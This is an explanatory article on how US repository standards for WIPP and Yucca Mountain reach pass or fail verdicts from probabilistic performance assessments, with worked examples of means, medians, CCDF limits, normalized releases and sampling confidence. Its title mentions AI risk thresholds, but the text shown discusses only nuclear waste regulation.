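# How US repository rules judge compliance from probability distributions, and what that means for AI risk thresholds

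## What does a repository assessment produce, and what must a rule add before it can say pass or fail?

A geologic repository is a mine for the permanent disposal of radioactive waste. Workers dig tunnels hundreds of metres down, fill them with waste and seal them. The rock and the waste containers then have to keep the radioactivity away from people. The United States runs one repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico. The country has also studied Yucca Mountain in Nevada since the 1980s but has never put waste there.

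Before either site may take waste, the Department of Energy (DOE) has to show that the repository will stay within a legal limit for 10,000 years and, at Yucca Mountain, for up to a million. Because nobody can test this by waiting, DOE submits a performance assessment, a computer analysis that projects how the repository could behave and how likely each outcome is. The analysis produces a spread of outcomes, most of them harmless and a few perhaps very bad. A limit alone does not determine whether such a spread complies, so regulators must add a procedure for reaching a verdict from it. US agencies have argued over that procedure for four decades, often in court, which makes the repositories a useful case for anyone trying to limit a risk that no one can measure directly, including developers of advanced AI.

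### Two sites and three agencies

WIPP lies about 30 miles east of Carlsbad, in a bed of salt roughly 2,150 feet down. Salt creeps under pressure, so it slowly closes around the waste buried in it. The plant takes transuranic waste, mostly clothing, tools and debris from nuclear weapons work that are contaminated with plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. It has operated since 1999, according to KANW's *New Mexico US Sen. Heinrich, Rep. Vasquez announce $10M for ‘relief route’* (2026), in which Senator Martin Heinrich calls it the country's only deep repository for defense waste. It was still burying waste from Idaho in early December 2026, according to the Rio Grande Sun's *Feds Tout Nuke Waste From Idaho to WIPP* (2026).

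Yucca Mountain is a ridge of tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. DOE's plan would put spent fuel from power reactors there, along with high-level waste, the very radioactive residue left after reprocessing such fuel. The Washington Examiner's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (2026) puts the planned tunnels roughly 1,000 feet underground. Amargosa Valley, a farming community of just over 1,400 people, is about 18 miles to the south, and its groundwater is a large part of Nevada's objection to the site.

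DOE is the applicant at both sites, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the health standard for both. EPA also certifies that WIPP complies, and must recertify it every five years. But at Yucca Mountain, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear facilities, decides whether the repository complies. By law, NRC must make its licensing rules consistent with EPA's standard.

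There are two standards because of a lawsuit and later legislation. In 1985 EPA issued a general standard, 40 CFR 191 (part 191 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations), intended for any repository. A federal appeals court sent the disposal provisions back to EPA in 1987. In 1992 Congress reinstated most of them, told EPA to replace the rest, and exempted Yucca Mountain, according to EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008). Another 1992 statute ordered a separate standard for the Nevada site, which became 40 CFR 197. Part of the motive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* (2008), was concern at DOE and NRC that parts of the general standard might be impossible or impractical to meet there.

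| | WIPP | Yucca Mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | Transuranic defense waste | Spent fuel and high-level waste |
| Rock | Salt | Tuff |
| Applicant | DOE | DOE |
| EPA standard | 40 CFR 191 | 40 CFR 197 |
| Who rules on compliance | EPA | NRC, under 10 CFR 63 |
| Period | 10,000 years | Up to 1 million years |
| Late 2026 | Open | No construction, no waste |

### Where the law stands in late 2026

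Yucca Mountain remains the only site that the law allows as a candidate for spent fuel, but Congress has given it no new money since fiscal year 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). DOE applied for a construction licence in June 2008. The Obama administration then moved to abandon the project, but a court ordered NRC in 2013 to continue the review, and NRC's staff concluded that the repository would meet all applicable standards. The staff nevertheless advised against authorizing construction until DOE had secured land and water rights and a supplement to the environmental impact statement was complete. NRC finished that supplement in 2016 and then had almost no money left. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse*, the licensing proceeding is still suspended and the required hearing has not resumed. DOE's assessment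 has therefore passed a staff review but has not gone through the adversarial hearing in which Nevada could challenge it.

The current administration is considering sites other than Yucca Mountain. In July 2026 DOE chose Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah as finalists for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include disposal sites. Nevada's senators reintroduced a bill to strike Yucca Mountain from the law. A DOE spokesperson acknowledged in the Pahrump Valley Times article *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’* that the law's exclusivity clause would probably have to change, but Congress had not changed it by the autumn.

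The standards have changed less than the politics. EPA's web page *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, updated in March 2026, still lists the 2008 version as current. NRC is rewriting many of its rules under a presidential order, but its 2026 proposals concern other parts of the code. One would revise 10 CFR 20, the general radiation-protection rules, and according to NRC (2026) would keep the existing dose limits for the public. Another covers low-level and "Greater-Than-Class-C" waste. The only visible effect on 10 CFR 63 is the loss of a proposed security rule. Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reports that the commission dropped this proposal, which had been pending since 2007 and had nothing to do with doses.

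40 CFR 191 is the more likely of the two standards to be revised. It covers every site except Yucca Mountain, so a repository at a new site would fall under the same standard as WIPP. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, wants EPA to replace it, starting from the Yucca Mountain standards. In 2024 a Senate spending bill included $250,000 for EPA to begin, less than the $635,000 the agency had requested (Nuclear News, *Senate includes $250k for EPA generic repository*, 2024). EPA does not appear to have published a proposal since. If the country picks a new site, someone will have to choose between the two ways of judging a spread of results or invent another.

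### How a performance assessment works

Analysts begin by listing features, events and processes, meaning anything about the site or its future that could release radioactivity or contain it. For Yucca Mountain, EPA requires DOE to consider climate change, earthquakes, volcanoes and corrosion of the waste containers. A separate part of the standard covers a future driller who bores through a container into the groundwater below. The analysts estimate how likely each item is and how much it would matter, drop those the rule allows them to drop, and combine the rest into scenarios.

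The models also need numerical inputs, many of which are poorly known, such as how fast the container metal corrodes and how easily water moves through the rock. For each of these, analysts choose a probability distribution, a range of possible values with a weight on each, based on measurements where they have them and expert judgment where they don't. The computer then draws one value for every input. Together, these values give one complete description of the repository that the evidence does not rule out.

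With those values fixed, the models run in sequence. Water reaches the containers, the containers fail at some date, radionuclides dissolve and travel with the groundwater, and a person living downstream drinks from a well and eats food grown with its water. The output is a release or a dose for each year. One run with one sampled set of values is called a realization. Analysts repeat the run hundreds of times with fresh draws. Because the draws follow the assigned probabilities, each realization gets equal weight.

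That tally includes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty concerns which chance events will happen, such as whether and when someone drills into the waste, which no study today can reveal. Epistemic uncertainty concerns fixed quantities that people don't know well, such as the permeability of a layer of rock, which more boreholes would help them estimate more precisely. Analysts can keep the two apart by nesting the calculation. They fix one set of values for the unknown quantities and work through the possible chance events to get a full probability distribution of outcomes. Then they draw another set of values and repeat the calculation. The result is a family of distributions, one for each state of the rock and containers that the evidence allows. Alternatively, they can average over both kinds of uncertainty and report a single figure.

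All of these probabilities depend on the models and on the list that the analysts started with. A process missing from that list appears in no realization, however many are run. In 2008, DOE projected that the mean dose at Yucca Mountain would peak at 2 millirem (mrem) a year, a fiftieth of the limit that applies after 10,000 years. (The millirem is the US unit of radiation dose in these rules, and 100 mrem equal 1 millisievert.) But DOE cautioned, as the Congressional Research Service noted at the time, that the estimate could change if opponents successfully challenged its assumptions during licensing. A large margin under the limit protects against modest errors in the inputs, but it protects much less if the model has the wrong mechanism for how water reaches the waste.

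### Ten invented runs and one limit

A small example shows how much is left to decide once the computing is over. The numbers are invented and describe no real site. Suppose that an assessment consists of ten equally likely realizations, and that the highest dose to a neighbour in each, in mrem a year, is:

0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 20, 60, 300

Suppose also that the limit is 15 mrem a year, which is the real limit at Yucca Mountain for the first 10,000 years.

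The ten values add up to 395.8, so their mean, or arithmetic average, is 39.6 and the repository fails. The median, which has half the results above it and half below, is 3, midway between the middle values of 2 and 4, and the repository passes comfortably. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten values multiplied together, is about 3.4. It amounts to averaging the logarithms, so a result ten times too high and a result ten times too low cancel out.

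| Test against a limit of 15 mrem a year | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39.6 | Fails |
| Median | 3 | Passes |
| Geometric mean | 3.4 | Passes |
| Mean without the 300 mrem run | 10.6 | Passes |
| Worst run | 300 | Fails |
| Runs under the limit | 7 of 10 | Depends on the share required |

The 300 mrem run supplies about three quarters of the total. If the other nine runs had all been zero, the mean would still be 30, twice the limit, and without the 300 mrem run it would be 10.6. The median would stay at 3 even if the four highest runs were each a million mrem, a lethal dose. Someone who distrusts the extreme run, perhaps because it came from an unlikely combination of pessimistic inputs, will find the mean too sensitive to it, while someone who thinks the limit exists to prevent such a result will find the median useless. Arithmetic can't settle this, because they disagree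 about what the limit is for.

A percentile is the value below which a stated percentage of results fall. Seven of the ten runs fall below 15, so this repository would just pass a rule that required compliance at the 70th percentile and fail one that required it at the 80th. The mean, 39.6, is higher than eight of the ten results, so it does not represent a typical run. Ten runs are too few to determine percentiles near the top. By the definition above, the 90th percentile could be anything from just over 60 up to 300.

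The whole spread fits on one graph, a complementary cumulative distribution function, or CCDF. For every possible dose, the curve gives the probability of exceeding it. Here the probability of exceeding 1 mrem is 0.6, of exceeding 15 mrem 0.3, of exceeding 100 mrem 0.1, and of exceeding 300 mrem zero. Such a curve displays the rare, large outcomes that the median leaves out. It also contains the mean, since for a quantity that is never negative the mean equals the area under the CCDF:

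$$\text{mean} = \int_0^\infty P(\text{dose} > x)\, dx$$

In the example, the flat stretch of the curve between 60 and 300 mrem is only 0.1 high but 240 mrem wide, so it adds 24 of the 39.6 mrem. A rule can therefore set its limit on the curve, with one ceiling on likely small outcomes and another on unlikely large ones. EPA did something similar for releases at WIPP.

It also matters why the ten runs differ. If they differ because of epistemic uncertainty, the true dose is one of the ten values, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the site is a bad one. If they differ because of aleatory uncertainty, the site may be well understood, and 300 mrem may be the dose if a drill hits a container. The mean is 39.6 mrem either way. But more study could reveal a bad site before anyone buries waste there, while the risk from drilling has to be reduced in other ways, such as with markers, records and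 stronger containers.

### What the rule has to supply

A rule must specify which quantity it limits. WIPP's standard mainly limits the total radioactivity that escapes over 10,000 years, with a probability attached to each size of release. Yucca Mountain's limits the annual dose to one person. A dose limit, unlike a release limit, requires assumptions about who lives nearby, so EPA defined a "reasonably maximally exposed individual" in the vicinity of the site. The National Academy of Sciences, whose advice Congress required EPA to follow for Yucca Mountain, had recommended a limit on risk. EPA instead set a dose limit of 15 mrem a year and calculated the corresponding risk of fatal cancer as about seven in a million per year. If scientists revise their estimate of how many cancers a millirem causes, the dose allowed under a risk limit changes automatically, while a dose limit stays the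 same.

The rule must then name a statistic, and the ten runs show that this choice can change whether a repository passes or fails. In 2005, EPA proposed the median for Yucca Mountain's later period, but it returned to the mean in 2008.

"Confidence" can refer to two different requirements. A regulator can require that a large share of the realizations comply, say 95 in 100, or that there are enough realizations to make the chosen statistic trustworthy. If a 300 mrem outcome has one chance in ten, an assessment of ten realizations will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), and the repository may then pass on the mean by luck. Three hundred realizations would almost never miss it, but they would miss an outcome with one chance in a thousand about 74% of the time. An applicant who honestly reports the mean of a small sample can still be badly wrong, and the mean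 will be too low whenever the sample contains no extreme outcome.

Leaving out an event has the same effect as deleting a run. If the 300 mrem result came from a volcanic eruption and the rule allowed analysts to discard eruptions as too improbable, the mean would be 10.6 mrem and the repository would pass, even though nothing about the site had changed. The Academy found no scientific basis for predicting what people will do thousands of years from now, so nobody can assign a well-founded probability to someone drilling into the repository. For Yucca Mountain, EPA tests drilling separately from the main dose test, using a prescribed scenario.

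Last is the period. EPA's 2001 standard for Yucca Mountain set limits for 10,000 years, although DOE's own projections had releases peaking after about 400,000. A repository could have complied in full while its worst years lay outside the test. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cutoff, because the Academy had advised assessing compliance at the time of greatest risk, and the 2008 revision added a limit of 100 mrem a year from 10,000 years to a million. Extending the period makes the choice of statistic matter more, because uncertainty about the site grows the further out the model runs. A standard result for one common skewed distribution, the lognormal, gives a feel for the size of the effect:

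$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the dose, which measures how widely the dose is spread. The mean is about 1.6 times the median when σ is 1, about 7 times when σ is 2, and about 90 times when σ is 3. When σ is 3 and a repository's median dose is a fiftieth of the limit, two regulators with the same model output and limit could reach opposite verdicts if one used the mean and the other the median.

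## How does the WIPP standard limit both the size and the probability of a release?

WIPP's standard limits the CCDF itself. Under the containment requirement, Section 191.13 of EPA's general standard, the total radioactivity that escapes during the 10,000 years after disposal must have less than one chance in 10 of exceeding limits that EPA tabulated for each radionuclide, and less than one chance in 1,000 of exceeding ten times those limits. EPA set the two probabilities in 1985, and both were still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* in February 2026.

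Radioactivity counts as released once it reaches what EPA calls the accessible environment. According to the Federal Register (1985), where EPA published and explained the rule, this means the air, the land surface, rivers, lakes and oceans, and any rock or groundwater outside a controlled area around the site. The controlled area can extend at most 5 kilometres from the waste. Plutonium that seeps a few hundred metres through the rock and stays there is therefore not counted as a release, while contaminated mud that a drill carries to the surface is counted immediately. EPA drew the boundary this way because it expected the surrounding rock to provide much of the containment.

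The calculation uses the total release rather than the dose to any person. EPA worried that a limit on individual doses alone would encourage dilution, since a repository that leaked into a large river would give each person a tiny dose while exposing many more people. A limit on the total release removes that incentive.

### Adding up different radionuclides

A curie is a quantity of radioactivity equal to 37 billion decays a second. Analysts can't just add up the curies that escape, because a curie of thorium in the environment does far more harm than a curie of technetium. Each radionuclide therefore has its own release limit, which grows with the amount of waste in the repository. For transuranic waste, the limits are set per million curies of alpha-emitting transuranic radionuclides with half-lives above 20 years, such as plutonium-239. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to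 Part 191* gives the example of a hypothetical repository with three million such curies, where every limit triples.

| Radionuclide | Limit per unit of waste (curies) | Limit for three units (curies) |
|---|---|---|
| Thorium-230 | 10 | 30 |
| Plutonium-239 | 100 | 300 |
| Americium-241 | 100 | 300 |
| Strontium-90 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Technetium-99 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

To combine radionuclides, analysts divide each one's total release by its limit and add the ratios. Suppose that over 10,000 years the three-unit repository loses 120 curies of plutonium-239 and 600 curies of strontium-90:

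$$R = \frac{120}{300} + \frac{600}{3{,}000} = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$$

The sum, R, is the normalized release, which DOE and EPA express in "EPA units". Here R is 0.6, which is under the limit of 1. If both releases doubled, to 240 curies of plutonium and 1,200 of strontium, R would be 1.2 and exceed the limit, even though each release would still be below its own limit.

Adding the ratios makes sense because EPA derived all the limits from the same number of cancer deaths. In the example, the plutonium uses two fifths of that allowance and the strontium one fifth. The allowance is also proportional to the amount of waste, so a larger repository may release more. For plutonium-239, an R of 1 is 300 curies out of three million, or one ten-thousandth, and the fraction would be the same at a site ten times larger.

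### Reading the graph

On the standard graph, the horizontal axis shows the normalized release and the vertical axis shows the probability of exceeding it. Both scales are logarithmic because the results span many orders of magnitude. The horizontal axis runs from 0.0001 to 100 units in the *Total Normalized Releases* plot in EPA's *Recertification CARD No. 34*, which reviews DOE's 2004 application to renew WIPP's certification.

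The two limits are points on this graph, one at a release of 1 and a probability of 0.1, the other at a release of 10 and a probability of 0.001. A CCDF complies if it passes below both. Because a CCDF never rises from left to right, one that is below 0.1 at a release of 1 stays below 0.1 for all larger releases. The limits can therefore be drawn as a staircase, with one step at 0.1 between releases of 1 and 10 and a lower step at 0.001 beyond that. The lower step continues indefinitely, so the rule sets no stricter probability limit for a release of 100 than for one of 10.

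The height of the curve above a given release on the horizontal axis is the probability of exceeding that release. Going across from 0.1 on the vertical axis to the curve gives the release that has one chance in 10 of being exceeded, which must be below 1 unit. In the test calculation that EPA required DOE to run before EPA first certified WIPP in 1998, that release was about 0.12 units on the average curve, roughly an eighth of the limit.

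### How one curve arises

DOE produces each curve by drawing one value for each uncertain input and then simulating many futures with those same values. WIPP's original application had 57 uncertain inputs.

According to the Department of Energy's *Results of Performance Assessments* (2014), each curve comes from 10,000 simulated futures, each 10,000 years long. The futures have the same rock and waste, and differ mainly in when and where people drill into the repository while looking for oil, gas or minerals. For each future, the program adds up everything that escapes and converts the total to EPA units. It then counts how many futures exceed each possible total and divides those counts by 10,000 to get the CCDF.

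An invented case shows the arithmetic. In its 1985 guidance, EPA assumed that analysts need not suppose more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years at a site near sedimentary rock. If the waste covers a tenth of a square kilometre, that rate means three hits on average. Chance spreads the number around that average, so that about 5% of futures have no hit at all and about eight futures in 10,000 have ten. Suppose the fixed inputs imply that each hit brings 0.2 units to the surface. Probability theory (the Poisson distribution) then gives the expected counts:

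| Total release (EPA units) | Hits needed to exceed it | Futures that exceed it, out of 10,000 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,502 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5,768 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 6 | 839 | 0.084 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 119 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 51 | 0 | Practically zero |

The last column plotted against the first is the CCDF. It passes, because 0.084 is below 0.1 and a release of 10 units practically never happens. If the waste were slightly weaker than assumed and each hit brought up 0.25 units, five hits would be enough to exceed 1 unit. About 18% of futures have at least five hits, so the curve would fail. Because a 25% increase in one poorly known quantity can reverse the result, DOE repeats the whole procedure with 300 sets of inputs, and compliance depends on the average of the 300 curves.

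In the real calculation, the release per hit also varies with the time and place of drilling, which smooths the curve. Even so, 10,000 futures give only a rough estimate of the probability of rare releases. If a curve is exactly at the lower limit, with one chance in 1,000 of exceeding 10 units, only about ten futures exceed 10 units, and another random batch could easily have contained seven or thirteen.

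The drilling rate matters more than this sampling noise, and more computing cannot make it more accurate. EPA conceded in 1985 that nobody could arrive at a "correct" probability of intrusion, so it capped the assumptions instead. Besides limiting the number of boreholes, the guidance made exploratory drilling the worst intrusion that analysts had to consider, and let them assume that the drillers would soon notice something was wrong. EPA also let analysts assume that some knowledge of the site would survive, reasoning that salt could otherwise look worse than rock that contains waste less well. Salt isolates waste very well, but it is easy to mine and often lies near other resources. For WIPP, EPA later replaced the generic ceiling with a rate taken from the region's own drilling history. Under either approach, the shape of the curve depends heavily on a drilling rate that EPA told the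 applicant how to choose.

### Why must a tenfold release be a hundred times rarer?

Between the two limits, the release grows tenfold while the permitted probability falls a hundredfold. If EPA had wanted to hold expected harm constant, it would have fixed the product of probability and release. One chance in 10 of exceeding 1 unit would then pair with one chance in 100 of exceeding 10 units. The rule demands one chance in 1,000, which is ten times stricter. On the logarithmic graph, the straight line through the two points is

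$$P = \frac{0.1}{R^2}$$

where P is the permitted probability of exceeding a release R. With equal expected harm, the denominator would be R rather than R squared.

EPA's health model does not support the extra factor of ten in strictness for large releases. It assumes that deaths rise in proportion to the release, so ten releases of 1 unit cause as many deaths as one release of 10. There are other reasons to be stricter about large releases, since a disaster may do damage that a count of deaths leaves out, and analysts may be more likely to underestimate rare events than common ones. But EPA explained the two probabilities by the kinds of event each would cover. The higher one was for expected leaks and fairly likely disruptions, mainly drilling. The lower one was for the likelier natural disruptions, such as movement on a fault or the collapse of rock above dissolving salt. The hundredfold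 ratio seems to follow from those two choices rather than from any worked-out view about large accidents.

The standard also constrains the curve loosely, because it sets limits at only two points. A repository certain to release 0.99 units would pass. One with an 11% chance of releasing 1.1 units, and otherwise no release, would fail, although its expected release is 0.12 units, about an eighth of the first repository's. Anyone who cares only about the expected number of deaths should prefer the second repository. It fails because the containment requirement limits the probability of exceeding a set release, and places no limit on how much a repository releases below that amount.

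### Where the numbers came from

EPA started by estimating how many deaths a repository would cause. It modelled several repositories, each holding the waste from 100,000 metric tons of reactor fuel, enough to include all the commercial spent fuel that existed in 1985 and what the reactors then running would still produce. EPA projected between about 10 and a little over 100 premature cancer deaths in 10,000 years. It then estimated how many people would have died if the uranium ore for that fuel had stayed in the ground, where groundwater slowly leaches radium and uranium out of it. Depending on the assumptions, its estimates ranged from 10 to 100,000 deaths.

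The agency chose 1,000 deaths, or one every ten years on average. It thought repositories could meet that level at little extra cost, and it described 1,000 as no more than the midpoint of the range for unmined ore. That range runs from 10 to 100,000 deaths, so 1,000 is its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, while the ordinary midpoint is about 50,000. The agency therefore used a geometric average for its benchmark, years before anyone argued over whether to use one for compliance.

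Next, EPA calculated how many curies of each radionuclide would cause 1,000 deaths if released. It divided that number by 100 to get a limit for 1,000 tons of fuel, which corresponds to 10 deaths, and rounded to the nearest power of ten, so every limit in the table is 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Rounding alone can change a limit by a factor of about three in either direction, so the difference between an R of 0.9 and an R of 1.1 means little for health.

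EPA said that compliance would allow "no more than" 1,000 deaths, but a repository can comply with almost one chance in 10 of exceeding 1 unit, the release that corresponds to 1,000 deaths. The agency warned that the death count was speculative, meant for comparing risks and not a reliable forecast.

EPA also did not intend 1,000 deaths as a general measure of acceptable risk. It wrote that the rule set no precedent for other disposal problems, and that it might have chosen quite different standards if repositories had not performed so well in its models. The level largely reflects what engineers at the time believed rock and containers could achieve. The modelled repositories were mostly for commercial fuel. EPA generally did not run similar assessments for defense waste because the plans for it were still unsettled, so the standard WIPP has to meet came from calculations about a different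 kind of waste.

EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews the agency's technical work, thought the level of 1,000 deaths was too strict. A subcommittee of the board recommended relaxing it by at least a factor of ten, partly because society accepts larger risks from other activities and partly because DOE might be unable to prove compliance over such long periods. EPA kept the level, arguing that results from better models confirmed that repositories could meet it, and that it should respond to uncertainty by requiring less proof.

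### The argument over numerical probabilities

The rule EPA proposed in 1982 was ten times stricter on probability. It divided releases into "reasonably foreseeable" ones, with more than one chance in 100 over 10,000 years, and "very unlikely" ones, with between one chance in 100 and one in 10,000. In August 2026, DOE's guidelines for choosing sites still reproduced that superseded wording in *Appendix I to Part 960* of the Code of Federal Regulations.

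NRC objected to putting numbers on these categories. It argued that estimates of the probability of geologic events could be so uncertain that nobody could tell in practice whether a repository complied. It proposed defining the categories in words, by reference to the geologic processes that might cause a release. EPA sought a second round of public comment on the question. Some commenters agreed with NRC, but most wanted to keep the numbers. The Science Advisory Board's subcommittee also strongly supported keeping them, provided that the probabilities were much less restrictive and EPA was sure that they were practical to meet and would not create serious obstacles to licensing, "legal or otherwise".

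The drilling rate at WIPP shows that NRC had identified a real problem. But wording such as "very unlikely" would not have removed the uncertainty. Someone would still have had to decide whether a given fault was very unlikely to move, with less obligation to explain the decision. A numerical limit at least requires the applicant to state an estimate that opponents can challenge, though a calculated 0.08 can look far more solid than the guesses behind it.

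EPA kept numerical probabilities but made them easier to meet by raising both tenfold, to one in 10 and one in 1,000. It cited further work on the uncertainty of estimates for events such as fault movement. It dropped the two named categories and attached the probabilities directly to the total release. It also added a paragraph stating that proof of a repository's future performance is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Containment requirements*, 2006). DOE must instead show a "reasonable expectation" of compliance. EPA avoided NRC's established phrase, "reasonable assurance", because it had come to imply more confidence than anyone could have in a projection over 10,000 years.

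EPA also attached nonbinding guidance on how to do the calculation. Under this guidance, not every projection had to meet the limits, and agencies could rely on the projections they found more realistic. EPA would consider changing the rule if repositories that clearly isolated waste well still could not be shown to comply.

EPA did not rely on the numerical limits alone. Its "assurance requirements" also call for precautions that do not depend on the calculation, such as several different kinds of barrier, permanent markers and monitoring after closure. Analysts may not count on guards or maintenance for more than 100 years. NRC disputed EPA's authority to impose these requirements, and the two agencies agreed that EPA's version would not apply to sites that NRC licenses. It does apply to WIPP, so DOE must meet these requirements there as well as produce a passing curve.

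The 1987 court decision interrupted the containment requirement without changing it. The judges objected to the separate limits on individual doses and groundwater, but the release limits also lost their legal force until Congress acted in 1992. EPA's replacement groundwater section took effect in January 1994, and the release limits in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) have the same values as in 1985. EPA applied those limits when it certified WIPP in 1998.

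## How does WIPP turn hundreds of probability curves into one verdict?

WIPP's containment requirement limits a CCDF, but a performance assessment produces 300 of them, one for each realization. Nobody knows which realization has the true inputs, and some produce far worse curves than others. In its 1985 guidance, EPA said only that not every projection had to meet the limits. In 1996 it issued binding criteria for WIPP alone, 40 CFR 194, and Section 194.34 sets out how DOE must reach one verdict from the many curves.

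### What Section 194.34 requires

FindLaw's *§ 40.194.34 Results of performance assessments* reprints the section's six paragraphs, (a) to (f). Under (a), DOE has to assemble its results into CCDFs that cover "all significant processes and events". Under (b), it has to document a probability distribution for every uncertain input. According to EPA's *Compliance Application Review Document (CARD) No. 34*, which reviews DOE's 2009 application, WIPP's models use about 1,700 parameters, most of them constants. For the final 2009 calculation, DOE counts 56 uncertain parameters and EPA counts 75. EPA expected DOE to give the data source for each uncertain input and the shape, range, mean and median of its distribution.

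Paragraph (c) requires random samples from the entire range of every distribution, so DOE cannot document a pessimistic value and then exclude it from sampling. Paragraph (d) sets a minimum number of curves, and (e) requires DOE to display the full range of them. The verdict depends on (f), which requires DOE to show, with 95 percent statistical confidence, that the mean of the "population" of CCDFs meets the containment requirement. No paragraph requires every curve, or any particular share of them, to pass.

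### Where the number 300 comes from

Paragraph (d) requires DOE to generate enough curves that, at releases of 1 and 10 EPA units, the highest curve has at least a 0.95 probability of lying above the 99th percentile of the population. The population is all the curves DOE would get if it kept sampling indefinitely from the same input distributions. The paragraph doesn't specify how many curves DOE must generate to meet this requirement.

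Take a release of 1 unit. Every curve has one value there, its probability of exceeding 1 unit, and 1% of the population has values above the 99th percentile. A single random curve misses that top 1% with probability 0.99. If the curves are independent, all n of them miss it with probability 0.99 to the power n, so DOE needs

$$1 - 0.99^n \ge 0.95, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.07$$

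The smallest whole number that meets the requirement is 299. EPA accepted a DOE analysis that put the number at 298, which gives a probability of 0.94996 and reaches 0.95 only after rounding. DOE ran 300 curves, which is enough under either figure.

The formula assumes independent draws, but WIPP's draws are not independent. DOE uses Latin hypercube sampling, which forces the sample to spread out. The computer divides each input's distribution into 100 slices of equal probability and draws one value from each slice. It then combines the values of the different inputs into 100 complete sets, at random in the textbook version. DOE runs this procedure three times with fresh draws, and each batch of 100 realizations is called a replicate. The draws within a replicate are dependent because if one realization uses a value from the top slice of the salt's permeability, for example, no other realization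 can.

EPA accepted the formula anyway, reasoning that Latin hypercube sampling covers the ranges better than plain random sampling. Two simple cases suggest that this is right. If a single input determined the release, every replicate would contain a value from the worst 1%, while 100 independent draws would contain one only 63% of the time. If the worst 1% arose only when two inputs were both in their highest tenth, three replicates would miss it 3.6% of the time, against 4.9% for 300 independent draws. The advantage shrinks further as the worst outcomes depend on more exact combinations of inputs, and it can vanish. The figure of 299 therefore strictly applies to independent random sampling, which WIPP doesn't use, but it probably errs on the safe side.

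### The average curve decides

To get the mean CCDF, analysts take each release size in turn and average the 300 probabilities of exceeding it:

$$\bar{P}(R) = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300} P_i(R)$$

Suppose, for example, that 290 curves give a 0.01 chance of exceeding 1 unit and the other 10 give a 0.8 chance. The mean is (290 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.8) / 300, or about 0.036, well under the allowed 0.1. The repository passes even though 10 of its curves exceed that limit eightfold and account for almost three quarters of the mean.

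| Chance of exceeding 1 unit, curve by curve | Curves over 0.1 | Mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 at 0.01, 10 at 0.8 | 10 | 0.036 | Passes |
| 266 at 0.01, 34 at 0.8 | 34 | 0.0995 | Passes |
| 265 at 0.01, 35 at 0.8 | 35 | 0.102 | Fails |
| 299 at 0.1003, 1 at zero | 299 | 0.09997 | Passes |

The last row is an unusual case, but it follows from the rule as written (leaving aside the confidence requirement). The mean measures the total chance of exceeding the limit for someone who knows neither which description of the rock is true nor when anyone will drill. As with the ten invented doses, the average doesn't show the reason for the spread. A mean of 0.036 might reflect a modest risk under every description of the site, or a 1-in-30 chance that the site is a bad one.

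A single outlying curve can push the average over the stricter limit much more easily. That limit requires the chance of exceeding 10 units to be below 0.001, so if one of 300 curves has a chance above 0.3, the average breaks the limit even if all the others are at zero.

In DOE's final 2009 calculation, one of the 300 curves crossed the limit at 1 unit, far from the other 299. According to DOE's *Compliance Recertification Application 2014* (2014), direct brine releases dominated that curve. These occur when a borehole hits waste under high pressure and contaminated brine rises to the surface over hours or days. New data on the waste had raised the calculated solubility of its radionuclides, and the program that calculated releases could allow more brine to escape than was assumed in the program that calculated how much of the radionuclides dissolved. DOE called the resulting releases overestimates,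 while EPA wrote only that they "may be pessimistic". EPA concluded that the curve did not affect compliance, because compliance depends on the mean of the 300 curves.

The curve did raise the mean, though. It gave more than a 0.1 chance of exceeding 1 unit, which alone added more than 0.0003 to the average there, and that average was only a little over 0.001. In that calculation, the mean CCDF was above the 90th percentile of the curves at the 0.001 level, so at least nine in ten curves were below the mean there.

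### What the 95 percent measures

Another 300 realizations would give a slightly different mean, so (f) concerns how far the sample mean could be from the true mean. The usual formula for the error of an average assumes independent draws, but Latin hypercube draws within a replicate are not independent. The three replicates are independent of one another, so DOE computes a mean CCDF for each, averages the three, and uses the scatter among them to set confidence limits with Student's t-distribution, which is standard for very small samples.

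Suppose that the three replicates give a 0.030, 0.036 and 0.042 chance of exceeding 1 unit. Their mean is 0.036 and their standard deviation 0.006. For a two-sided 95 percent interval, the t-distribution multiplies the standard error by 4.30 when there are only three values, where a large sample would need about 2:

$$0.036 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{0.006}{\sqrt{3}} = 0.036 \pm 0.015$$

The upper limit, 0.051, is under 0.1, so the repository passes. If the replicates had given 0.010, 0.030 and 0.068, the mean would still be 0.036, but the upper limit would be about 0.109 and DOE would have failed to show compliance. More computing could then bring the upper limit below 0.1 without any change to the site.

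The 95 percent means that if DOE redrew all its samples many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals computed this way would contain the population mean. It doesn't mean that 95 percent of the curves comply, or that WIPP is 95 percent likely to stay within its limits.

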